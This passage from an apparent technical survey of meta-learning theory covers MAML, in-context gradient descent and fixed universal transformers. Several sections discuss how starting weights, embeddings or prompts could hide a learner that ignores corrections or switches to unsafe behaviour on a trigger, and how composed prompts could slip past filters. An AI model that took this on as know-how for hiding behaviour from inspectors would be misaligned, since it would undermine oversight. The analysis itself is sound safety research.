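The model has to recover the label from the gradient of the loss. In the proof, the prediction before the step is 0, and the gradient of the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - \hat y)^2$ at that point is $-y$, which determines the label. The absolute error $|y - \hat y|$ has a gradient of −1 for every positive label, so labels of 2 and 7 give the same gradient. Finn and Levine exclude it for this reason, along with the hinge loss, whose gradient is also constant over wide ranges. The exclusion matters less when the label can only be −1 or 1, because recovering its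 sign is then enough.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, also qualifies. With three classes and equal initial probabilities, an example of the first class gives the gradient $(-\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$, and each other class gives a different one. Finn and Levine argue in their appendix that cross-entropy qualifies because a certain matrix is invertible. That matrix isn't invertible when the initial probabilities are equal, but their conclusion holds because each class still has its own gradient.

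With squared error, if the label is 0 and the prediction is already 0, the gradient vanishes and the model doesn't change. In the binary example with labels 0 and 1, the construction would therefore always answer 0 after seeing the label 0, so it could represent only 16 of the 256 learning algorithms. Coding the labels as −1 and 1 lets it represent all 256.

### Depth in practice

Ordinary universal approximation needs only one hidden layer, but this proof relies on depth. Finn and Levine tested whether MAML also needs depth in practice. Each task was to learn a degree-3 polynomial, with coefficients between −1 and 1, from 40 points in one gradient step. They compared networks with one to five hidden layers and about 40,000 parameters, and also trained ordinary networks that received the polynomial's coefficients as inputs. One hidden layer was enough for the ordinary networks, but MAML did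 better with more depth.

The comparison with one hidden layer is weaker than it looks, because that network was much smaller than the others. A single layer with 40,000 parameters performed poorly, so the experiment used a layer of 250 units instead, which has only a few thousand parameters. The networks with two to five layers were matched in size.

*When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot* (Arnold, Iqbal and Sha, 2019) gives a cleaner demonstration. Its tasks are noisy straight lines through the origin, with slopes drawn at random around 0. The model $\hat y = cx$ can fit any such line, and its best starting weight is $c = 0$. If the true slope is 2 and the step size is 0.1, one step on the average loss moves $c$ only to 0.2. The model $\hat y = abx$ can fit the same lines, but if it starts at $a = 1/\sqrt{0.1} \approx 3.16$ and $b = 0$, one step moves $b$ to about 0.63,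 which makes $ab$ exactly 2.

The second weight works as a learned step size, because the step moves the slope $a^2$ times as far as it would in the one-weight model. Meta-training can also choose a bad value for $a$. If $a$ were $\sqrt{3}$ times larger, the same step would take the slope to 6, which is further from 2 than where it started.

Arnold and colleagues also added purely linear layers to image classifiers. After adaptation, these layers can be merged into the layer before them, so they don't let the classifier compute any new functions. On CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small photographs, the linear layers raised MAML's accuracy from 62.2% to 66.1% in a network with two convolutional layers and from 70.9% to 74.4% in one with four. In a network with six convolutional layers, they gave little or no benefit.

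Arnold and colleagues also used a separate network to transform the gradients of a two-layer classifier. The classifier's accuracy on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, rose from 66.6% to 96.6%. The improvement was smaller for deeper classifiers. They concluded that the upper layers of a deep model already transform the gradients that reach the layers below. If so, MAML does learn something like an update rule, and stores it in the starting weights. Arnold and colleagues accept Finn and Levine's argument that a sufficiently large network can meta-learn, but point out that it doesn't establish how large is sufficient.

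### Tasks outside the training range

MAML and recurrent meta-learners can represent the same algorithms, so Finn and Levine looked for a practical difference between them. They compared MAML with SNAIL and MetaNet, two leading systems of 2017 that feed the whole dataset through a network. In one domain, the models learned sine curves from five points each, after meta-training on curves with amplitudes between 0.1 and 5 and phases between 0 and $\pi$. In the other, they learned to classify Omniglot characters from one example per class.

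All three systems performed similarly on tasks like those in meta-training. But MAML's performance fell less than that of the other two when they were tested on amplitudes between 5 and 10, phases between $\pi$ and $2\pi$, and stretched or slanted digits.

They also ran MAML's inner loop for more steps than in meta-training. On the sine curves, a model meta-trained for 5 steps kept improving with further steps, especially on tasks outside the training range. On Omniglot with 20 classes, taking 100 steps on the same 20 images did not reduce the MAML model's test accuracy, while a randomly initialised network fitted the 20 images perfectly and failed on new ones.

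These were small tests against systems that are now old, and later results are mixed. The most direct follow-up comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared MAML with RL² and VariBAD, two meta-learners whose recurrent networks adapt with fixed weights. Their score is 0 for an agent no better than an untrained one, and 1 for an agent as good as one trained from scratch on the new task. All the tasks lay outside the meta-training range:

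| Method | Find a goal | Find a goal, reward only nearby | Run at a new speed | From target speeds to directions | Between two robot bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², with gradient steps | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, with gradient steps | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

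With fixed weights, the recurrent systems barely adapted. When Xiong and colleagues kept training all of the systems' weights on the new task, VariBAD matched or beat MAML on four of the five task sets. MAML's advantage therefore seems to come more from taking gradient steps at test time, which any of these systems can do, than from its starting weights. The comparison somewhat favours gradient steps, because the fixed-weight versions adapted over only a few episodes while the others had a much larger budget.

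MAML can also do worse than meta-learners with memory on unfamiliar tasks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which MAML earned a reward of about −500 on such tasks, while meta-learners with memory earned about −100. The survey notes that MAML relies on the best weights for different tasks being close enough together that a few steps from one starting point can reach any of them.

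According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gradient-based methods usually need several episodes to estimate a useful gradient, while a recurrent network can change its behaviour as soon as new information arrives. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that when fixed-weight learners face tasks outside their training range, their performance declines at most in proportion to a measure of how far the tasks have shifted.

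Experiments on language models are closer to current systems. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) meta-trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 so that one gradient step on a passage would have the same effect as putting the passage in the prompt. They tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts. The original model answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in the prompt, but only 47.3% after one gradient step on it. Meta-training raised accuracy after the gradient step to 58.6%, or to 72.0% when they limited the step to a low-rank change in the weights.

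Zhang and colleagues suspected that more training data would have narrowed the gap further, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network of this size could close it.

### Why a gradient step need not follow the data

At the end of the one-shot proof, Finn and Levine remark that their construction can produce any desired function after the update, even if someone has chosen the data or the loss to make the gradient point in the wrong direction. Their remark is about expressive power, but it also implies that some starting weights can produce bad behaviour from a correct gradient. Using gradient descent as the inner loop therefore does not by itself ensure that a learner follows its data.

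In the binary example, one gradient step can produce all 256 learning algorithms. They include the 240 that break the refusal rule and the 192 that fail the correction test, in which changing the label must change the answer. All 256 can start with the same weights everywhere except in $h_{\text{post}}$. The switch keeps $h_{\text{post}}$ off while the model processes the training example, so $h_{\text{post}}$ receives almost no gradient and has almost no influence on the update. A record of every weight change would therefore be almost the same for a learner that repeats its labels and one that reverses them.

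This also limits what we can learn from MAML's code. We can read the update rule, but the learning algorithm also depends on the starting weights, which are as hard to interpret in MAML as in any other network.

Finn and Levine do see a built-in preference for sensible learners. They expect that a much simpler network, without separate channels for $x$ and $y$, will be enough if the data and loss are informative. On this view, a learner that follows its gradient can be represented by a much simpler network than one that goes against it. That seems plausible as a tendency, and MAML's results outside the training range fit it. But the one-weight model is a reason not to rely on it too much, since there the two kinds of learner differ only in the shape of one curve.

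In practice, MAML can ignore its data even when nobody designed it to. Yin, Tucker and colleagues, including Finn and Levine, changed one detail of the Omniglot test in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019). Researchers normally shuffle the labels between tasks, so a character might be class 3 in one task and class 11 in the next. Yin and colleagues gave each character the same label throughout meta-training, so a model could succeed by remembering the labels without using the examples in each task.

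MAML then scored 7.8% on new characters, with 20 classes and one example of each, compared with 5% for guessing. Penalising the information stored in weights that the inner loop doesn't adjust raised the score to 83.3%. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) describes the same failure, in which the starting weights memorise all the training tasks and the inner loop hardly changes them.

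Yin and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system that recommends prescriptions and treats each patient as a task. It could memorise the patients in its training set and learn to ignore medical histories, which would make it accurate on those patients but poor at adapting to new ones. They note that gradient descent could in principle still use a new patient's history. In practice, the starting weights can be so unsuitable that a few examples don't help.

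An agent that gathers its own data can also fail by never collecting the data it needs. In the navigation task with rewards only near the goal, MAML scored 0.00 because the agent kept exploring the area where it had found goals during meta-training. It never reached the new goal, so it received no signal to learn from. The starting weights determined which data the gradient was computed from, as well as how the resulting update changed the model's behavior.

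The theorem covers a single step whose size the designer knows. In the one-weight model, a step size of 0.01 would move $w$ only to 0.01 for the label 1. The contrary curve still has slope 1 there, so the prediction would be 0.01, which has the right sign. Developers could also try to use the effect by choosing starting weights from which harmful fine-tuning fails. Such weights would have to work for whatever step size and number of steps an attacker chose, which the theorem does not guarantee.

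## Can one fixed transformer run any learning algorithm it is given?

MAML's gradient step runs in hand-written code, but a transformer can carry out the same step in its activations while its weights stay fixed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2023) showed that a single layer is enough when the model is linear and the loss is squared error. In later constructions, the input specifies the algorithm instead of the weights, so one fixed transformer can run many different learners.

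### Gradient descent in one attention layer

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers. In an attention layer, weight matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. For each token, the layer computes scores by taking the inner product of that token's query with every key. It then adds up the values, weighted by these scores, and uses the sum to update the token. Standard transformers first pass the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax, which gives linear attention.

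Suppose the prompt contains two examples from a line through the origin, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, and the test input is 3. Gradient descent starts with slope $w = 0$ and step size $\eta = 0.2$. The average gradient is $-(1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4)/2 = -5$, so one step moves the slope to 1, and the prediction for the test input is 3.

The attention layer computes the same result differently. Its keys and queries select the $x$ entry of each token, and its values select the $y$ entry. The test input's scores with the two examples are $3 \cdot 1 = 3$ and $3 \cdot 2 = 6$, so the weighted sum of the labels is $3 \cdot 2 + 6 \cdot 4 = 30$. A final weight matrix multiplies this sum by $\eta/N = 0.1$, where $N$ is the number of examples, and the result is again 3.

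The layer also updates the training tokens. It subtracts each token's new prediction from its label, which leaves residuals of 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights then works on these residuals and adds $0.1\,(3 \cdot 1 + 6 \cdot 2) = 1.5$ to the test prediction, bringing it to 4.5. Two ordinary gradient steps give the same result. Each further layer performs one more step, and the predictions approach the correct answer, 6.

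The slope estimates at successive layers match those of the earlier recurrent learner with $r = 0.5$. Reversing the sign of the final weight matrix reproduces the runaway learner.

Other constructions handle more complicated models. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) emulates backpropagation in a two-layer network by passing the input through the same layers repeatedly. *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2025) simulates $L$ gradient steps on an $N$-layer network with a transformer of $(2N + 4)L$ layers, so ten steps on a three-layer network take 100 transformer layers.

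### Choosing an algorithm from the data

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, built transformers for standard methods including least squares, logistic regression and ridge regression. Their basic tool is an $(L+1)$-layer transformer that approximates $L$ steps of gradient descent for many smooth, convex losses, with error that grows only in proportion to $L$. They replaced the softmax with a ReLU for technical convenience.

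Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, which helps when the labels are noisy. For a line through the origin, it can choose the slope that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2.$$

For the two examples above, the solution is $w = 5/(2.5 + \lambda)$. Without a penalty the slope is 2, and $\lambda = 2.5$ shrinks it to 1. The best $\lambda$ depends on how noisy the labels are, which is usually unknown in advance.

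Bai and colleagues proved that one transformer can choose $\lambda$ itself, without being given it in the prompt. The transformer splits the examples in the prompt into a training part and a validation part, runs ridge regression on the training part with several values of $\lambda$, and keeps a value that does well on the validation part. If the validation example here were $(3, 6)$, the slope of 2 would predict it perfectly and the slope of 1 would predict 3, so the transformer would drop the penalty.

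They constructed a second mechanism that computes a summary statistic of the prompt before any learning starts. This statistic can determine, for example, whether the transformer runs a regression method or a classification method. Ordinary transformers also selected between algorithms in experiments. On tasks with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, one trained transformer came close to the lowest achievable error at both noise levels after 20 examples, which no single value of $\lambda$ could match.

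The same kind of switch could select an unwanted learner. A transformer that tests a statistic of its data and then runs one of two algorithms is structured like a learner that behaves well until its data contain a trigger. Bai and colleagues didn't study this case, but their construction doesn't require both algorithms to be desirable.

In all these constructions, the weights contain the algorithm or a small set of algorithms. The same is true of a more general result by Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025). *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* shows how to construct, for any class of functions, a transformer that predicts reliably from a few examples of a function in that class. A different class may need a different transformer.

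### Putting the algorithm in the prompt

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, asked whether the prompt could supply the algorithm as well as the data. The version they published in 2026 separates two cases, which they call the task-specific mode and the prompt-programmable mode.

The task-specific mode still builds the algorithm into the weights. For any continuous function $f$ (the published version requires a continuous derivative) and any bounded range of inputs, there is a single softmax attention layer, with a linear map before it, whose outputs come within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of

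$$f(w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

for every example $i$. The prompt contains the current weights $w$ next to the data. With $f(u) = u$, this expression is the gradient of the squared error on one example. At $w = 0$ the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ give −2 and −8, whose average is the −5 computed above. Other choices of $f$ give the gradients of other losses.

The prompt-programmable mode uses one fixed module of two softmax attention layers to approximate any algorithm that a single attention head can carry out. A head is one set of query, key and value matrices. The prompt lists the entries of these three matrices alongside the data, so changing the entries changes the algorithm. The module uses them to compute the queries, keys and values that the target head would have computed, and its output is within $\varepsilon$ of the target head's output.

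Softmax makes this kind of reading possible because it concentrates weight on the largest score. If two tokens have scores of 10 and 0, the first receives 99.995% of the weight. Hu and colleagues design the prompt so that the right entries score much higher than the others, which makes the layer work almost like a lookup table.

The method needs wide tokens. Suppose each data token has 8 numbers and the target's three matrices are 8 by 8, for a total of 192 entries. Every token in the prompt also carries two copies of these entries, one of which the construction multiplies by the token's position, and a position marker with one number for each token in the prompt. In a prompt of 20 tokens, each token grows from 8 numbers to 412. The module's weight matrices grow with the position marker, so a module of one size doesn't handle every prompt length.

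The library of algorithms is also limited to what an attention head can implement, such as one step of gradient descent, linear regression or ridge regression. Hu and colleagues' theory of switching algorithms covers finite libraries, and their proofs concern modules made only of attention layers. They also show that a single layer with one head is enough for some families of algorithms, but it needs longer prompts. In their experiments, switching worked between methods such as ridge regression and the lasso, which uses a different penalty. They suggest that large pretrained models may similarly hold a library of algorithms and choose among them according to the prompt. This suggestion goes well beyond their theorems, which are about weights and prompts designed for each other.

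*In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* (2026), a follow-up by Hu and a partly different team, extends the approach to a broad class of continuous sequence-to-sequence functions. It also proves that prompts for simple subprograms can be combined so that the same fixed transformer runs the composition of those subprograms. According to Chen's *DeepThink* (2026), the transformer is fixed only after someone has specified the class of functions, the accuracy and the maximum length of a composition. So the theorem gives a transformer for each specification, but not a single transformer that works for all of them.

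Prompts are harder to screen when they can combine subprograms. One subprogram might predict a label and another might swap 0 and 1. Each is harmless and useful alone, but run in sequence they produce a learner that reverses what it was taught. A filter would therefore have to check the combination as well as each subprogram.

### A whole network in the prompt

*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, whose fixed transformer imitates a network described in its prompt, gives a bound on the length of the prompt. The transformer generates a sequence of tokens, and successive tokens carry out the layers of the "virtual" network. For a target function with $p$ inputs and $\beta$ continuous derivatives, a prompt whose length is proportional to

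$$\varepsilon^{-p/(2\beta)}$$

is enough to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$.

A learning algorithm is a function of its dataset and test input, so the bound applies to any learning algorithm that is smooth enough. In the earlier example with five training inputs of ten numbers each, $p$ is 65. If the algorithm has only two continuous derivatives, reducing the error to a tenth multiplies the length of the prompt by about $10^{16}$. With 65 derivatives, the factor is only about 3. These lengths suffice, but some algorithms may have much shorter descriptions.

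The prompts here are "soft", meaning their tokens can be arbitrary lists of real numbers. A person typing text can only choose from the finite set of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Unlike language models, this transformer also does not sample its output tokens from a probability distribution.

*Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) shows that, besides making predictions, a frozen transformer can run algorithms that generate new data. These include a form of diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The prompt supplies the data to imitate and the starting point.

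### Fixed universal transformers

Hu and colleagues approximate a target that fits into one attention head. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) proves an exact result about entire transformers. The targets have only attention layers and belong to a class defined by the number of layers $L$, the number of heads per layer $H$, the number $d_{\text{in}}$ of entries in each input token, and the size $d$ of each head's queries and keys.

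A fixed universal transformer for this class has constant query, key, value and output matrices. The one thing that varies is an embedding matrix $E$, which multiplies every input token before the first layer and turns its $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers into $m$ numbers. The transformer is universal if for every target $T$ in the class there is some $E$ such that

$$\mathrm{UT}(XE) = T(X)$$

for every input $X$ of every length. The same $E$ must work for all inputs. If $X$ contains a dataset and a test input, $T$ may be any in-context learner in the class, and $E$ determines which one the fixed transformer runs.

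The proof takes the target apart into paths. A path selects one head in each layer, so there are $H^L$ paths, and the target's output is the sum of their contributions:

$$A^{L,h_L} \cdots A^{1,h_1}\, X\, M^{1,h_1} \cdots M^{L,h_L}.$$

The attention matrices $A$ determine how much each token takes from the others, and the matrices $M$ change the numbers within each token. Each $M$ combines a head's value and output matrices. A transformer that reproduces every $A$ and every product of $M$s reproduces the target.

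Liu and colleagues store all of this in $E$, in blocks that form a tree. The root holds the query and key matrices for the first layer. It has one branch for each first-layer head, and each branch leads to the query and key matrices for the second layer, already multiplied by that head's $M$. The tree continues this way down to the leaves, which hold the complete products.

The fixed matrices then only need to select the right blocks. Their entries are all 0 or 1 and encode nothing about the target. Each head's value matrix keeps the branch for that head and sets the other branches to zero. The query and key matrices select the blocks for the current layer, and the output matrix selects the leaves.

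The embedding needs enough room for the tree. The construction works whenever $m$ is at least a threshold $\overline{m}$. With one head, $\overline{m}$ is $L + 1$ times the larger of $2d$ and $d_{\text{in}}$. With two or more heads, it is

$$\overline{m} = 2dH\,(1 + H + H^2 + \dots + H^{L-1}) + d_{\text{in}}H^L.$$

For two layers with $d = d_{\text{in}} = 8$, the blocks take up the following numbers of columns:

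| Contents of the blocks | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys for layer 1 | 16 | 32 |
| Queries and keys for layer 2 | 16 | 64 |
| Complete products | 16 | 32 |
| Total | 48 | 128 |

These dimensions are sufficient but not always necessary. With one head, the last block needs only 8 of its 16 columns, and another construction by Liu and colleagues uses only 40 in total. With two heads, $E$ has $8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$ entries, which happens to be the number of weights in the target.

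The balance gets much worse with depth. A ten-layer transformer needs 176 dimensions with one head per layer, but 40,928 with two. A transformer with 12 heads in each of 12 layers has about 9 trillion paths, and for tokens of 8 numbers the formula gives about 230 trillion dimensions.

Some of this growth is unavoidable for any method that copies the target's attention matrices. Liu and colleagues prove that such a method needs $m \geq H^{L/2}$, even if it is given the attention matrices and each input token is a single number. For 12 heads and 12 layers, this minimum is about 3 million. They leave open whether a fixed transformer could imitate the target's outputs with a smaller $m$ without copying its attention matrices.

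### Random transformers are universal too

Liu and colleagues prove that universal transformers are common, even though the 0/1 matrices look highly contrived. If the fixed weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and $m$ is at least $\overline{m}$, then with probability 1 the resulting transformer is universal, meaning the same fixed weights work for every target in the class.

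Matching a target means solving the linear equations $ER = W$, where $R$ depends only on the fixed weights and $W$ only on the target. A solution exists for every $W$ if the columns of $R$ are linearly independent, which a nonzero determinant guarantees. The determinant is a polynomial in the random weights, and it isn't zero everywhere because one choice of 0/1 weights makes it 1 or −1. Such a polynomial is zero with probability 0, just as a random real number is almost never a root of a given cubic.

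This match is stronger than the one in the earlier theorem about random weights and trained biases, which guaranteed only an approximation. The learning algorithm must still be supplied from outside, here through $E$. On real computers, which have finite precision, rounding errors can become large if the columns of $R$ are nearly dependent, and a guarantee that holds with probability 1 doesn't rule this out.

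In experiments, Liu and colleagues trained only the embedding and output matrices and left everything else fixed. In deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced, the 0/1 transformer reached 100% accuracy and the random ones averaged 94.4%. In a harder task, the model must find the previous occurrence of the current symbol, take the symbol after it, and repeat this lookup. With three lookups, the 0/1 transformer scored 39.2% and the random ones 32.6%, compared with 20% for guessing and 99.5% for a fully trained transformer.

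Two additions raised the scores to 100% and 92.6%: residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer, and layer normalization, which rescales each token. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier low scores to the difficulty of training.

The theory extends exactly to residual connections and to the gated form of the feed-forward layers that transformers place between attention layers, though this requires even larger embeddings. It does not extend to layer normalization, the component that helped most in the experiments. If every input is zero, $XE$ is zero whatever $E$ is, so the universal transformer has only one possible output. A target's normalization layer can add any constant it has learned, so different targets can give different outputs on the same zero input, and the universal transformer can't match them all.

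### What the weights no longer determine

A developer can't tell which learner a universal transformer will run by inspecting its attention layers or checking that nobody has altered them. In the 0/1 construction, these layers are the same for a learner that follows corrections and one that ignores them, provided both belong to the class.

An inspector who also read $E$ would, in principle, have the missing information. In a language model, the embedding matrix is part of the trained weights and has one row for each vocabulary item. Users choose rows by typing text, but they can't edit them. The theorem by Liu and colleagues therefore doesn't show that a user could turn a deployed model into an arbitrary learner. It is more relevant to someone who has the weights and can replace the embedding.

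The prompt-based constructions are harder to inspect because they keep all the weights fixed, including the embedding. An inspector would also need to know the prompt and recognise the algorithm it encodes. A user of an ordinary chatbot could not enter most of these prompts, because they consist of real numbers rather than text. The theorem by Qiu and colleagues is closer to normal use because its prompts are finite, but it too relies on specially designed weights.

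Nobody designed the weights of deployed models to run arbitrary learning algorithms, and evidence suggests that these models learn in a more specialised way. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes in-context learning in models from the Qwen and Llama families as a lookup. "Reader" heads in the upper layers find matching positions in the prompt and retrieve what is stored there. Each head also gives a share of its attention to the first position, where there is nothing to retrieve, and this share stays constant however many items are stored. It was 34–36% for the sharpest readers in Qwen and 42–45% for those in Llama.

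If parts of the mechanism stay constant like this, inspecting a deployed model's weights could rule out more learners than the universality theorems suggest. But the formula that describes the readers' attention did not hold for longer prompts, so even this mechanism isn't fully predictable across settings. The work on readers also doesn't show that lookup is the only way these models learn.

The problem for inspection arises even if a network can run only two learners. We can add one input bit to the binary example. When the bit is 0, the network runs a learner that obeys the refusal rule, and when it is 1, the network runs "repeat the label", which breaks the rule. This network can run only 2 of the 256 learning algorithms, but a complete description of its weights doesn't settle which one will run. Bai and colleagues trained small transformers that switched between methods according to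 their data. For a deployed model, the practical question is whether any prompt it might receive selects an unsafe learner, which can happen even if the model is far from universal.

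## Which learning algorithms are out of reach, and are the unsafe ones among them?

The universality theorems apply to networks that can be as large as needed to fit their target, or that have unlimited precision. A real network has a fixed number of weights, each with a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only finitely many learning algorithms.

Suppose a learner's input consists of 65 bits, as in the earlier example. Each of the $2^{65}$ possible inputs can lead to a 0 or a 1, so there are $2^{2^{65}}$ learning algorithms. A network would need at least $2^{65}$ bits of weights to have a separate setting for each. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has only about $2^{44}$ bits, so it can't represent almost all of the algorithms. But nearly all of those it can't represent are patternless tables that no short program could produce. A learner that ignores corrections has a very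 short program, so this count gives no reason to think that real networks can't represent it.

### Memory and precision

A recurrent network with frozen weights must hold everything it learns in its activations. With 12 activations of 32 bits each, it has 384 bits of memory. Suppose it sees $n$ different inputs with random binary labels and must later repeat the label of any of them. Each of the $2^n$ possible sets of labels must leave it in a different state, so $n$ can't exceed 384. The Turing-complete recurrent networks described earlier avoid this limit only because their activations have unlimited precision.

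A transformer can look back at every token it has read, so its memory grows with the dataset until the context window is full. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as the size of one real window. At 100 tokens per example, a window of that size holds 2,560 examples.

Low precision also makes averaging difficult. "Predict the most common label" is a simple learning algorithm that a transformer can run by giving each of $n$ examples a weight of $1/n$. But if its numbers have only 8 binary places, the smallest positive weight is 1/256, and a weight of 1/1000 rounds to 0. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers that have fixed precision and answer immediately can solve only problems in a circuit class called AC⁰. Finding the majority of $n$ bits is provably outside this class, so no such transformer can predict the most common label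 for datasets of every length.

### The depth of a transformer

Letting the precision grow slowly with the input solves the averaging problem. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied transformers whose bits per value grow in proportion to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Numbering the positions in a million tokens takes about 20 bits. They proved that if such a transformer answers immediately, it can solve only problems in a larger circuit class, TC⁰.

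A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each gate in a TC⁰ circuit counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that these circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as inputs get longer and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. Transformers fall within TC⁰ because they process all tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers, each of which can be replaced by a few layers of gates. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) shows that they stay within TC⁰ even at numerical precision far beyond what is practical.

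The problems that are hard for TC⁰ seem to be those with long chains of dependent steps. Suppose a learner's examples are facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C", and for the test input it must decide whether some conclusion follows. Each deduction may depend on the one before it, and the chain can be much longer than the circuit is deep. This is a form of Horn-clause satisfiability, which Merrill and Sabharwal list among the problems their transformers can't solve exactly, provided TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

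Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it. The limit also applies only to inputs that are long enough. A transformer might handle every set of rules that fits in its context window, or answer correctly for most of the longer ones.

### What intermediate steps add

With chain of thought, a model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back before it answers. Every new token goes through all the layers again, so the depth of the whole computation grows with the number of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds:

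| Intermediate steps for $n$ input tokens | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most, problems that need memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | At least, everything that a finite-state machine can decide |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads its input. A recurrent learner with fixed precision is a finite-state machine. If a standard conjecture holds, no transformer that answers immediately can imitate all such learners on arbitrarily long data, but a transformer that writes one token per example can.

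The results for linear and polynomial numbers of steps assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly generalised normalisation step.

The simulation behind these results writes out the steps of a Turing machine, which is slow because the machine must move along its tape to reach a stored value. Textbook algorithms are written for a Word RAM, a computer that can read any memory cell in one step. Simulating $t$ of its steps on a Turing machine can take about $t^2$ tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that about $t \log^2(n+t)$ tokens are enough, or $t \log(n+t)$ if the program doesn't multiply or divide. For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 400 million tokens, or 20 million without multiplication and division, instead of a trillion.

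In the simplest of their constructions, the model writes every change to memory into its chain of thought as an address and a value. To read a memory cell, an attention head looks for the latest entry with that address. Li and colleagues proved their result for three designs, none of which is quite an ordinary transformer:

| Design | Width | Precision | Special requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide transformer | Grows with $\log^2(n+t)$ | Fixed | Each head reads only the latest of the best matches |
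| Continuous chain of thought | Fixed | Grows with $\log n$ | Each step passes on a vector as well as a token |
| Hybrid | Fixed | Grows with $\log n$ | A recurrent layer sits below the transformer layers |

The wide transformer needs new parameters as its inputs get longer, and training on short inputs would never have used them. It is still unknown whether an ordinary fixed-width transformer can run textbook algorithms this efficiently.

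Textbook algorithms include many standard learning algorithms, so a transformer with enough intermediate steps can run these too, including harmful versions of them.

### Learners written as code

A meta-learner can also output a program that does the learning. The limits above then apply to the network that writes the program, but not to the program, which can loop as long as necessary and use all of its computer's memory. For example, a language model could write a dozen lines of code that solve Horn-clause satisfiability for inputs of any length, even if it couldn't solve a long instance directly.

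In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of producing learning algorithms. They trained neural networks to serve as loss functions or optimisers, then trained other networks and fitted symbolic formulas to imitate these. They also asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose code and improve it after seeing how each version performed.

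For a loss function with seven inputs, the proposed code did worse than the networks on the training environments but best on new ones. For an optimiser with many more inputs, the proposed code failed badly. The method also needed a good existing algorithm to start from. In one case, the best proposal was very similar to Adam, the standard optimiser that the search had started from. So although code can express almost anything, the search mostly stayed close to known algorithms. Goldie and colleagues produced each algorithm in a single run with o3-mini, which is now well behind the best models, so current systems may search more widely.

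They rated the proposed code as highly interpretable and the networks as almost completely uninterpretable. Readable code is easier to inspect, but no general method can decide every question about what a program will do.

### Why most limits don't exclude unsafe learners

A limit on size, memory or depth would improve safety if it excluded unsafe learners and kept useful ones. There is an informal argument, not a published theorem, that such a limit would not separate the two. If the learners in a class can also apply a simple change to their outputs, each safe learner has an unsafe counterpart of nearly the same size.

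In the binary example, 16 of the 256 learning algorithms obey the rule "answer 0 whenever $x^*$ is 1". Flipping the output bit makes all 16 answer 1 whenever $x^*$ is 1, which breaks the rule. Changing a network's output from $N(v)$ to $1 - N(v)$ only requires reversing the signs of its output weights and adding 1. In a circuit, the flip takes one more gate, and in a program, one more line. A limit tight enough to exclude a safe learner's flipped version would therefore usually leave almost no room for the safe learner either.

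The flip works less well in the other direction. Only 16 of the 240 algorithms that break the rule obey it after a flip.

An unsafe twin can also be much closer to the safe learner, differing from it on only one input. In the network with eight hidden units, changing one output weight changes only one entry in the table.

Different changes break different constraints. All 64 algorithms that pass the correction test still pass when we flip their output, because changing a label still changes their answer. But all 64 fail if we feed them the label 0 regardless of the true label.

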